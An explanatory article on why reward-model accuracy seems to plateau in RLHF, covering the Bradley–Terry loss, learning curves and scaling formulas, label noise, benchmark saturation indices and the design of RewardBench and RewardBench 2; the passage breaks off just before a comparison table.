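# Plateaus in Reward-Model Accuracy: Measurement Limits, Label Noise, Data Limits and Changes of Method

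## What reward-model accuracy measures, and the argument that a plateau is a ceiling

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to reflect how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model writes answers and learns from their scores. People are too slow and too expensive to rate every answer in a training run, and nobody has a formula for a helpful reply or a good summary. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human choices between answers and train the reward model to predict which answers people would choose in other cases.

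Reward models are usually measured by accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Accuracy tends to rise more slowly as developers add training comparisons, and sometimes it stops rising. Some researchers think such a plateau is the limit of the method and want a different kind of judge, while others attribute it to the data.

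### From a human choice to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) drew several summaries of each of many Reddit posts and paid labellers to pick the better summary in each pair. They then trained a reward model on those choices. Finally, they trained a language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. A team can repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the improved model's output.

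Each choice yields a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the answer the labeller preferred. Lambert gives a simple example in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF. The prompt is a request for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer is that molecules in the atmosphere scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other is that light interacts "with the atmosphere and stuff". The labeller picks the first, which becomes the "chosen" answer, and the second becomes the "rejected" one.

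Real pairs are often closer than that, and the label doesn't record how close. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a language model and, at each turn, choose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate collection, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The workers also marked how strongly they preferred their choice. The team discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and treated the rest alike, however strong the preference. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta tried including preference strength in the training formula for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

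A reward model starts as an ordinary language model. The language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, from which it normally predicts the next word. Developers add a small linear layer that converts the hidden state at the end of the answer into a single number, so researchers call the result a scalar reward model.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the log loss

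A label says which answer won, while the network produces a score for each answer separately. The link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, which gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) \approx 1/1.45 \approx 0.69$. The reward model predicts that 69% of judges would agree with the labeller, or that one judge would agree 69% of the time.

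The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that the zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt separately. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt give no reason to think that an answer scoring 1.2 on one prompt is as good as an answer scoring 1.2 on another.

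Training adjusts the network so as to lower the log loss, which for one pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's choice:

$$L = -\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

For the pair above, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller had picked the other answer, the same scores would have given that choice a probability of 31% and a loss of 1.17. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69 whichever answer the labeller picks. The gradient that widens a pair's gap is equal in size to one minus the predicted probability of the labeller's choice, so it is 0.31 at a gap of 0.8 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. Pairs that the network already ranks correctly by a wide gap therefore have little further influence on it, and most of the gradient comes from pairs that it scores nearly alike or gets wrong.

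### How the score steers a language model

The language model that the scores train or steer goes by the name of policy. In reinforcement learning the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

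Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_0$ the policy before reinforcement learning. The penalty grows as the policy makes an answer much more likely than it was under $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied. It also keeps them similar to the answers the reward model was trained on, because scores for very different answers are extrapolations.

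Best-of-N is simpler and leaves the policy unchanged. It draws N answers from the policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. In an example from Lambert, four answers score 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, so the user gets the second. If the developer then trains the policy on the winning answers, the procedure is called rejection sampling. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses their size. An answer that scores far above the others changes the policy more than one that scores slightly above them.

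### What accuracy counts

To measure accuracy, developers hold back some preference pairs from training and count how often the reward model puts the chosen answer on top. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives the usual definition for a test set $S$ of prompts $x$ with chosen answers $y^+$ and rejected answers $y^-$, in which a tie counts as half:

$$\text{acc}_S(r) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y^+,y^-) \in S} \left( \mathbb{1}[r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[r(x,y^+) = r(x,y^-)] \right)$$

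Guessing gives an accuracy of 50% on tests with two answers, and 25% on tests with one right answer and three wrong ones. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the four-answer format partly to leave more room between guessing and a perfect score. Accuracies from the two formats are not directly comparable, because 75% with two answers and 62.5% with four are both halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

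Accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap. A chosen answer that scores 0.01 above the rejected one counts as much as one that scores 5 above it. Log loss also depends on the size of the gap, so the two measures can diverge. The table shows an invented reward model's results on four test pairs at two points in its training.

| Pair | Earlier gap | Earlier loss | Later gap | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
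| 1 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 1.2 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 1.70 | −0.4 | 0.91 |
| Average loss | | 0.82 | | 0.44 |
| Accuracy | 75% | | 75% | |

The loss has almost halved, but accuracy has not changed. The reward model became more confident about the pairs it ranked correctly and less confident about the ones it ranked incorrectly, without changing any rankings. Accuracy can also rise while the loss gets worse, as happens when one pair's gap goes from −0.1 to 0.1 and another's goes from −1 to −3.

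*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a pattern similar to the table's in the training of a judge that writes its verdict as text, with a helpfulness score for each of two answers and a ranking. The judge's developers rewarded correct rankings and also scores close to the target scores. In 78% of the groups of verdicts they sampled, every verdict picked the same answer, so the ranking reward was identical across the group and did not distinguish between the verdicts, but the reward for close scores still could. According to the paper, the judge's calibration kept improving at that stage, rather than its accuracy.

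Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Bai and colleagues checked it by sorting test pairs by the gap between the two responses' scores and comparing the accuracy at each gap with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which a reward model should be right 69% of the time at a gap of 0.8 and 95% of the time at a gap of 3. Their reward models for helpfulness alone followed the curve closely. Those trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together were slightly under-confident, being right somewhat more often than their gaps implied. A well-calibrated reward model will be wrong on many close pairs. It can become more accurate and stay calibrated only if it learns to tell apart responses that it now scores nearly alike.

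A reward model can get worse, as well as better, with little change in its accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped a random share of the labels in Anthropic's public comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers was far more sensitive. It fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong in a network of 86 million parameters, and when about 33% were wrong in one of 2 billion. Much of this difference follows from how the two measures are calculated. Suppose 90% of judges prefer the same answer in a pair. If a tenth of the labels are swapped at random, the best prediction for that pair drops from 90% to 82%, and the score gap that expresses it drops from 2.2 to 1.5. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and that doesn't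 change.

A reward model's accuracy also depends on the test pairs, including how far apart in quality the two answers in each pair are. When Bai and colleagues kept only test pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They offered three reasons: telling good answers apart takes more skill, the training data held few very good answers, and two good answers tend to have similar scores.

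### Two meanings of "ceiling"

People who say that reward models have hit a ceiling may be making either of two claims, and the claims have opposite consequences.

A plateau may mean that no method, including a new architecture, could do better on these labels. If 5% of the labels in a test are mistaken, a flawless judge will disagree with those labels and score 95%. *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (Wang, 2025) estimates that about 95% of the labels in RewardBench, a widely used public test, are correct. The best reward models had already reached that level, and Wang thought that further tuning against the test would probably do harm. Disagreement among labellers can set a similar limit even when nobody has made a mistake.

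The other claim is that the current method cannot do better, but a different one could. It is usually made about scalar reward models that use the Bradley–Terry formula. The favoured replacement is a generative reward model, a language model that writes out a judgement before it gives a score or a choice. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that in two families of scalar reward models, the versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat those with 20 or 27 billion, "showing no advantage of scaling", whereas its own reasoning judges improved with size. *PaTaRM* (2025) attributes the problem to scalar models' need for large amounts of data. Its scalar baseline, trained on a small curated set, did worse on RewardBench than an older scalar model that had a weaker base model but far more training data.

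*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) suggests why a scalar reward model might stop improving. The label records which answer won but not why, so the model has to infer the reason from patterns across many similar pairs. It does this without reasoning about the individual pair, and it may settle on a feature that merely accompanies good answers. *RRC* (2026) extends the argument to the policy, claiming that rewards built from a generative reward model's rankings allow a higher "performance ceiling" in reinforcement learning than scalar rewards do. A reward model's test accuracy does not directly measure this ceiling, which is a limit on what the trained policy can achieve.

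### The argument, premise by premise

The observation behind the argument is common ground. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found "stagnant progress" in open reward models since September 2024, on the evidence that 16 of the top 20 entries on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or highly similar training data. Its remedy was better data. To get from stagnation to a change of method takes further premises, which papers in this field seldom list in one place. In full, the argument runs:

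1. Accuracy has stopped rising, although developers have gone on adding preference pairs, parameters or effort.
2. The test could still register a gain. If someone built a better reward model, its score would be visibly higher.
3. The remaining errors are not unpredictable disagreement. They fall on pairs where something in the prompt and the answers would have told a better judge which answer people prefer.
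4. More pairs, better pairs or a larger model would not remove those errors.
5. So the method must change.

This is an argument by elimination. Accuracy could stop rising because the test is no longer informative, the labels are unpredictable, the data are too few or too poor, the network is too small, or the method has reached its limit. Each premise after the first rules out some of these causes, until only the method remains. Anyone who thinks no method could do better on these labels must reject the second or third premise, even though they agree that there is a ceiling.

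The argument also rests on the premise, usually unstated, that higher accuracy is worth having. Developers value accuracy as a sign that the reward model will produce a good policy. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, point out that RLHF rests on many assumptions about how its parts fit together, including that the reward model captures human preferences. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls test accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because the score stands in for what people want and accuracy stands in for how well the score works in training. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the policy's own answers to the training prompts. These may have little in common with the answers in a public test, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that the measured accuracy may mislead when the two differ substantially.

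## How accuracy rises with more data and larger models

In the best-known learning curves, accuracy is still rising, contrary to the first premise of the ceiling argument. It rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training comparisons doubles, so each further point requires more comparisons than the one before. This slow growth is easy to mistake for a plateau and hard to distinguish from the approach to a real one.

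### The early learning curves

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, the three doublings of data added about 3 points and the six doublings of model size about 11. The comparisons had taken thousands of hours to label, so a fourth doubling would have taken thousands more and added about one point.

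Bai and colleagues also trained seven sizes of reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They summarised the results for their helpfulness comparisons in a formula, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.015 \ln(D/80{,}000) + 0.007 \ln(P/10^{11})$$

The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithms, but a conversion elsewhere in its appendix (log 10/400 ≈ 1/174) is correct only for natural logarithms. The formula gives an accuracy of 72% for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons. Doubling the comparisons adds 0.015 × ln 2 = 0.0104, or about 1 percentage point. Doubling the parameters adds about half a point.

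Gaining 5 points from data alone requires the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons to grow by 0.05/0.015 = 3.33. This means multiplying the comparisons by $e^{3.33} \approx 28$, from 80,000 to 2.2 million. Another 5 points would take another factor of 28, or about 63 million comparisons. Gaining 5 points from model size alone would take a model about 1,300 times as large.

The two papers report similar gains in accuracy per doubling of data, but the gain per doubling of model size is more than three times as large in one as in the other. They used different tasks and prepared their models differently. Bai and colleagues trained their reward models on comparisons made from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on the crowdworkers' choices. When Bai and colleagues trained their models on the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, the regular pattern broke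 down. Behaviour changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, a change that an average gain per doubling can hide. They suggested that this might be related to the size of the model that wrote the summaries, which had about 6 billion parameters.

The formula also rests on limited evidence. It is based on fewer than 100,000 helpfulness comparisons. Bai and colleagues trained on the data once and measured accuracy during training, so the points for small amounts of data come from early stages of the same training runs. When they mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the trends were only roughly logarithmic.

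Meta had far more data, with 1.42 million comparisons collected in weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023) describes training reward models of several sizes on this collection as it grew. Larger models did better on the same amount of data. The paper reports that accuracy "has not yet plateaued", which the researchers took as a sign that more labelling would improve it further. Later papers sometimes apply this statement to 2.9 million comparisons, but the researchers were tracking accuracy as Meta's own collection grew. The larger total includes 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets.

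Two details affect how much can be concluded from the statement. First, Meta kept replacing the chat model that wrote the answers, and the researchers warned that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on answers from a newer version. Later batches therefore made the training data more relevant as well as larger. Second, the accuracies were low. Meta's final helpfulness reward model scored 63.2% on Meta's helpfulness test, with 80.7% on pairs where the labeller had marked one answer as significantly better and 54.7% on pairs where the difference was negligible or the labeller was unsure. A curve can thus still be rising at 63% on one test while another has reached 72% with a fraction of the data, and neither number alone is enough to judge how much further accuracy could rise.

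### How steady growth comes to look flat

Suppose a team collects 10,000 comparisons a week and its reward model follows the formula of Bai and colleagues exactly. Going from 80,000 to 90,000 comparisons raises accuracy by 0.18 points. Once the team has 800,000, a week's work adds 0.02 points, and a full point takes another 760,000 comparisons, or about a year and a half. On a chart of accuracy against the number of comparisons, the curve appears to have stopped rising, even though the method hasn't changed. With the number of comparisons on a logarithmic scale, the same results form a straight line.

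Gains this small are also hard to detect because of test noise. Suppose two equally accurate reward models rank 100 out of 1,000 test pairs differently. Chance alone will typically separate their scores by about 10 pairs, or 1 percentage point, which is as much as doubling the data is expected to add. A team that compares this month's reward model with last month's on such a test will often find no improvement, and sometimes a decline, even though accuracy is rising at the expected rate.

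A more recent learning curve shows how the last step can wrongly suggest a plateau. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn from the strength of preferences, measured an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model in ten steps, from a tenth of its training data to all of it. The score rose from 33.2% to 52.6%, including a rise of 6.4 points when the data doubled from half to the full set. Over the last step, from 90% to 100% of the data, the score went from 52.7% to 52.6%, but that step is only about 0.15 of a doubling. At the curve's average rate of 5.8 points per doubling, it would have added only 0.9 points, while the reported spread of the scores at that stage was about 3 points.

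Logarithmic growth cannot continue forever, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Under the formula of Bai and colleagues, a model with 100 billion parameters would pass 100% at about 10 trillion comparisons. Disagreement among labellers will limit accuracy well before then. The formula describes the range that Bai and colleagues measured, and growth must slow somewhere beyond it.

### A curve with a ceiling and a curve without one

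Whether the bend is near or far is hard to tell from a short curve. Take the data term of the formula for a model with 100 billion parameters:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.72 + 0.015 \ln\left(\frac{D}{80{,}000}\right)$$

and compare it with an invented curve that levels off at 80%:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.80 - 0.08\left(\frac{D}{80{,}000}\right)^{-0.2}$$

The levelling-off curve approaches 80% accuracy but never reaches it, and each doubling of the number of comparisons shrinks the remaining gap by about 13%.

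| Comparisons | Logarithmic curve | Levelling-off curve | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 69.9% | 69.4% | 0.5 |
| 80,000 | 72.0% | 72.0% | 0.0 |
| 160,000 | 73.0% | 73.0% | 0.0 |
| 800,000 | 75.5% | 75.0% | 0.5 |
| 8 million | 78.9% | 76.8% | 2.1 |
| 80 million | 82.4% | 78.0% | 4.4 |

The logarithmic and levelling-off curves stay within about half a point of each other from 20,000 to 800,000 comparisons, a fortyfold range that few preference datasets exceed. But a team that wants 82% accuracy could reach it on the logarithmic curve by collecting a very large number of comparisons, while on the levelling-off curve it could never get there by adding comparisons of the same kind.

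The ceiling is just as hard to estimate. Curves that pass through 72% at 80,000 comparisons with the same slope as the levelling-off curve can have ceilings of 76%, 80% or 88%, depending on whether the exponent is 0.4, 0.2 or 0.1. At 800,000 comparisons, these curves reach 74.4%, 75.0% and 75.3%. Even with ten times as much data, ceilings 12 points apart therefore produce accuracies less than 1 point apart. With an exponent of 0.05, the supposed ceiling is above 100%, and as the exponent approaches zero, the curve approaches the logarithmic one.

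The small gains in a short learning curve therefore can neither establish nor refute the first premise of the ceiling argument. Meta's researchers reported that accuracy was still rising at 1.4 million comparisons, but accuracy would also rise as it approached a ceiling.

### What a sound extrapolation needs

Measuring how accuracy rises with data requires, at minimum, training sets that span several doublings, with models trained separately at each size. Doubling the training set each time (10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and so on) is more informative than adding a fixed amount, because if accuracy grows logarithmically, each doubling should produce the same gain, and any slowdown appears as smaller gains.

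Each size also needs repeated runs with different random seeds, because the order of the data and the starting weights of the scoring layer affect the result. If single runs at a given size differ by about 3 points, as the spread in *ResponseRank* suggests they can, averaging ten runs per size leaves a standard error of about 1.3 points in the difference between two sizes. Ten runs per size are therefore enough to detect a gain of 6 points per doubling, but not a gain of 1 point.

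The fitted curve must then include a constant term for the ceiling, and the team must report how uncertain that constant is. If values from 76% to 100% all fit about equally well, the experiment has not found a ceiling. A fit without the constant settles the matter by assumption. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) provides an example. Its authors trained reward models to recognise differences between policies, using large amounts of text without human labels, before tuning them on human preferences. Across five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, they fitted the validation loss as

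$$L = 0.9 \cdot N^{-0.0425}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. The fit is close, with an $R^2$ of 0.989, and implies that each doubling of model size lowers the loss by about 3%. But the formula has no constant term, so the loss it predicts heads towards zero however the real one behaves. It is also a formula for loss, and loss can fall without any change in accuracy.

A high $R^2$ is weak evidence for one curve over another. A logarithmic curve fitted to the levelling-off curve above, at six sizes from 20,000 to 640,000 comparisons, has an $R^2$ of 0.99, even though a logarithm keeps rising and the levelling-off curve approaches a ceiling. Fits can rule out curves that differ more in shape. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fits the improvement of the policy against the number of comparisons, up to 300,000, and the square root of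 the logarithm fits clearly better than a straight line or a plain square root.

Research on language-model pretraining, where such fits are more common, gives further reasons for caution. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that the fitted law can change with the range of computing power and the choice of learning curves. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that the fitted parameters of the law relating results to computing power stabilized only within the last 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude. It also found that the constant depended on how the researchers scored the models. On a set of school mathematics problems, the constant fell from about 2 to zero as they allowed more attempts per problem, and the apparent plateau disappeared.

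The best way to check the curves is to fit them to the smaller training sets and record the accuracy each one implies for the largest before looking at the result. In the invented example, this would distinguish the logarithmic curve from the levelling-off curve at 8 million comparisons if the test set were large enough, but probably not at 800,000.

### The same number of comparisons can buy different gains

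The accuracy gained by doubling the training data depends on the dataset. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) trained reward models from base models of 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public preference datasets, and tested them on held-back pairs from the same dataset. The gain per doubling was largest for SafeRLHF, a collection of comparisons about safety, at 2.4 to 4.7% depending on the model, compared with about 1% in the early curves. On all four datasets, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less per doubling than the smaller ones.

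Shen and colleagues also asked how much of a dataset a reward model needs to reach 95% of its final accuracy. For Anthropic's public comparisons, 10 to 25% was enough, while SafeRLHF required at least half. They concluded that SafeRLHF contains less redundant material. The comparison between datasets is useful, but the figure for Anthropic's data does not show that accuracy had levelled off. Under the formula of Bai and colleagues, which describes an early version of the same data and has no ceiling, a model that ends at 72% accuracy reaches 68.5%, or 95% of its final accuracy, after a tenth of the comparisons. Any such threshold is easier to reach early because guessing alone gives 50%.

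It is less clear why some datasets are more productive than others. Shen and colleagues tested one possible reason, how much the two answers in a pair differ. The answers within a pair are much more alike in Anthropic's data than in UltraFeedback, a dataset with machine-written labels. Compared with a random sample of the same size, choosing pairs with dissimilar answers often helped the smallest model but made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more. Label errors also had a modest effect on accuracy. With 30% of the labels reversed, most of the reward models kept more than 90% of their original accuracy. This measure again makes losses look small, because a model that drops from 70% accuracy to 50%, the level of pure guessing, still keeps 71% of its original accuracy.

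The benefit of more data may depend partly on whether it includes new prompts. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, enlarged a training set for mathematical reward models in two ways, starting from the same collection of 11,000 questions. They either kept all the questions and sampled more solutions to each, from 5 up to 40, or kept 40 solutions per question and added questions. They judged each reward model by how often the solution it picked from 4 or 64 candidates was correct. Both methods helped, but for a training set of a given size, new questions helped more than extra solutions. The gain from new questions showed no sign of levelling off within the experiment.

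The number of comparisons is an imperfect measure of how much data a team has. The 80,000 comparisons in Bai and colleagues' formula came from only about 20,000 conversations, at about four per conversation. A team that keeps collecting answers to the same prompts may see its accuracy curve flatten when a team adding new prompts would not. Data quality also matters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that adding uncurated pairs did not raise scores.

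More training data helps less when the test pairs come from a different source. Shen and colleagues also tested their reward models on RewardBench, whose pairs cover chat, reasoning and safety and do not come from the four training datasets. For most datasets and categories, more training data brought no improvement, and in some cases scores fell. The choice of dataset mattered more than its size. UltraFeedback was best for chat, Anthropic's comparisons for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety, regardless of the number of examples, and 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset.

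Of the studies of data size, this one most strongly supports the first premise, because accuracy stopped rising while comparisons were plentiful. It gives little support to the conclusion that the method must change. The reward models were still improving on pairs like those in their training data. Adding more of the old data had left the score unchanged, but a different dataset of the same kind raised it with the same method.

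### Larger models since 2022

Recent results on model size are mixed, partly because the increases in size differ. *SoliReward* (2025), which trained reward models for generated video, reports gains of up to 5 points between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on videos unlike those in training, and diminishing returns between 8 billion and 14 billion. The paper suggests that the largest model may have needed more data or more varied data. But the first increase is three doublings and the second is only 0.8 of a doubling, so even with a constant gain per doubling, the second gain would be about a quarter of the first.

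The reward models for computer code in *CodeScaler* (2026) are more evenly spaced in size. On RM-Bench, a public test, they scored 78.8% with 1.7 billion parameters, 82.9% with 4 billion and 84.1% with 8 billion. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points per doubling in size between the first two models and by 1.2 between the last two. Three sizes are too few to show whether the gain will keep shrinking. Training made a larger difference than size in one comparison, where the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat an older 7-billion-parameter reward model for code by more than 6 points.

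*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found that accuracy improved consistently with both model size and data on PRISM, a dataset of individual people's preferences. By contrast, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found only marginal gains for scalar reward models between 7 or 8 billion parameters and 70 billion, while generative reward models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. The marginal gain for scalar models is consistent with steady logarithmic growth, since the formula of Bai and colleagues predicts a gain of only 1.5 points from 8 to 70 billion parameters. It therefore does not show that scalar models have recently reached a limit, although advocates of a change of method can point to the larger improvement in generative models.

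Accuracy may sometimes stay flat because the test misses an improvement. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, the policy discriminators described above scored about the same on tests of human preference with 1.8 billion parameters as with 7 billion. The larger one produced clearly better results when used to train policies, so the authors concluded that the preference tests had missed a real difference between the two reward models.

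## When the test stops telling models apart

A flat score is evidence of a ceiling only if a better reward model would have scored visibly higher on the test. This second premise of the ceiling argument is doubtful for RewardBench, the first general test of reward models, but more plausible for later tests.

### RewardBench from 2024 to 2025

RewardBench came out in 2024 with 2,985 items, each a prompt with one better and one worse answer. The items come from 23 data sources and fall into four groups: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The overall score is the average of the four groups' accuracies.

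Lambert, one of the test's creators, recalled in his newsletter Interconnects that most of the leading models scored between 60% and 70% at release, with one above 80%. Within months the best had passed 90%, and he thought the field already needed a second version. The highest score in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, from 2025, is 97.8%, so a later model can score at most 2.2 percentage points higher, however much better it is.

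### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the best models' scores on it are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that the test seems to allow. A test that meets only the first condition has stagnated.

The best language models can get nearly the same score on a test whether or not they are close to the maximum. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so they had almost no room to improve. On LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, the best five were also within about a point of each other, but they scored around 79%.

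Saturation undermines the second premise directly, because a better model has no room to show its advantage. Stagnation is harder to interpret. The leading models may share a weakness that a better model would overcome, or the test may be too noisy to separate them. In slides on the same research, the EvalEval Coalition (2026) notes that stagnation can end after a breakthrough in model design, and gives the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI as an example.

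### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turned the first condition into a number between 0 and 1. The calculation starts with the standard error of a model's score $s$, which estimates how much the score would vary if the test had drawn other items of the same kind:

$$SE(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}$$

The usual formula divides by $n$, the number of items. Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root, so a test with 10,000 items is treated as if it had 100. They did this because the tests in their study ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have had tiny standard errors and very low index values.

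The next step compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$, by dividing the gap between them by its standard error:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{SE(s_1)^2 + SE(s_5)^2}}$$

The index is then

$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. For Math-500, the 500 problems count as about 22, which makes the standard error of the gap 3.4 points. The gap is 1 point, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

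Of the 60 language-model tests in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation, and 14 of those had 0.9 or more. In a regression on many test properties, age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Keeping the test items private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 tests kept them private.

The share of saturated tests rose from 42.9% among tests less than two years old to 54.5% among tests more than five years old, but the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. Test size predicts saturation partly because of the index's formula, in which more items give a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index for the same gap.

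The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It uses the best score so far as the test's ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, higher than Math-500's, even though its best models still miss about a fifth of the points.

### The index for RewardBench and its successor

RewardBench was one of the 60 tests. Its successor, RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports enough scores to calculate the index for both. The first and fifth models scored 97.8% and 94.4% on RewardBench, and 86.5% and 78.2% on RewardBench 2.

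| Effective test size | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (test size ignored) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Square root of the number of items | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Full number of items | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The same scores can therefore place both tests among the most saturated, in the middle or among the least saturated, depending on how much each item counts. Taking the square root of the item count treats RewardBench's 2,985 items as about 55, so a gap of 3.4 points equals fewer than two items. If all 2,985 items count, the same gap is almost seven times its standard error, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

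Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this choice mattered across their 60 tests. The ranking of the tests changed little, with rank correlations of about 0.9. But only 23% of the tests kept their saturation category (one of five) when the researchers ignored test size, and only 18% did when they used the full number of items. The index is therefore useful for comparing tests, but a fixed threshold such as 0.7 is not enough to determine whether a particular test is saturated.

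The categories also fit poorly with the definition behind them. Akhtar and colleagues treat two scores as indistinguishable when the gap is less than 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. With the square root, the gap between the first and fifth models is about one standard error on both reward-model tests. Those models are therefore indistinguishable by the definition, yet both tests would be categorized as only moderately saturated.

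A better estimate of effective size takes the test's design into account. RewardBench 2 gives its six subject areas equal weight, although the smallest has 102 prompts and the largest 495, so chance results in the small areas have a large effect on the total score. Calculating the error area by area gives the leading model a standard error of about 1.0 point, as if the test had about 1,100 prompts. The gap between the first and fifth models is still more than five standard errors, so by this measure RewardBench 2 could clearly tell the leading models apart in 2025.

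The index also depends on which models are on the list. Without the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, the top five on RewardBench in the same tables run from 95.1% to 93.9%, and the index is 0.93. Two models from that one team brought it down to 0.43, so a test in the highest saturation category could still register an improvement. A different list can also raise the index. Malik and colleagues' table of leading models on RewardBench 2 lacks the one that scored 86.5% and includes two that *Skywork-Reward-V2* does not list. Its top five run from 84.1% to 79.5%, which gives an index of 0.73 instead of 0.35.

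Some databases still classify tests simply as saturated or not. Stanford AIMS Lab lists *RewardBench* as saturated and its successor by Malik and colleagues as not saturated. This distinction is supported mostly by the level of the scores, since the two tests have similar gaps relative to their noise.

### How RewardBench 2 made room at the top

Malik and colleagues wanted prompts that were likely to be new to reward models. RewardBench had reused prompts from existing tests of language models. About 70% of the prompts in the new version are previously unreleased questions people had asked chatbots, which the WildChat project collected with users' consent. The team compared its prompts with twenty widely used tests to rule out overlap, and cut an initial set of about 3,000 to 1,865 by hand.

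In five of the six areas, the reward model must give one right answer a higher score than three wrong ones. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well on it, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the spread in scores among the right answers must be smaller than the gap between right and wrong answers.

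The table compares two scalar reward models. The first, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, had the highest RewardBench score in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* tables, excluding that paper's own models. The second is the paper's best model, which has 8 billion parameters.

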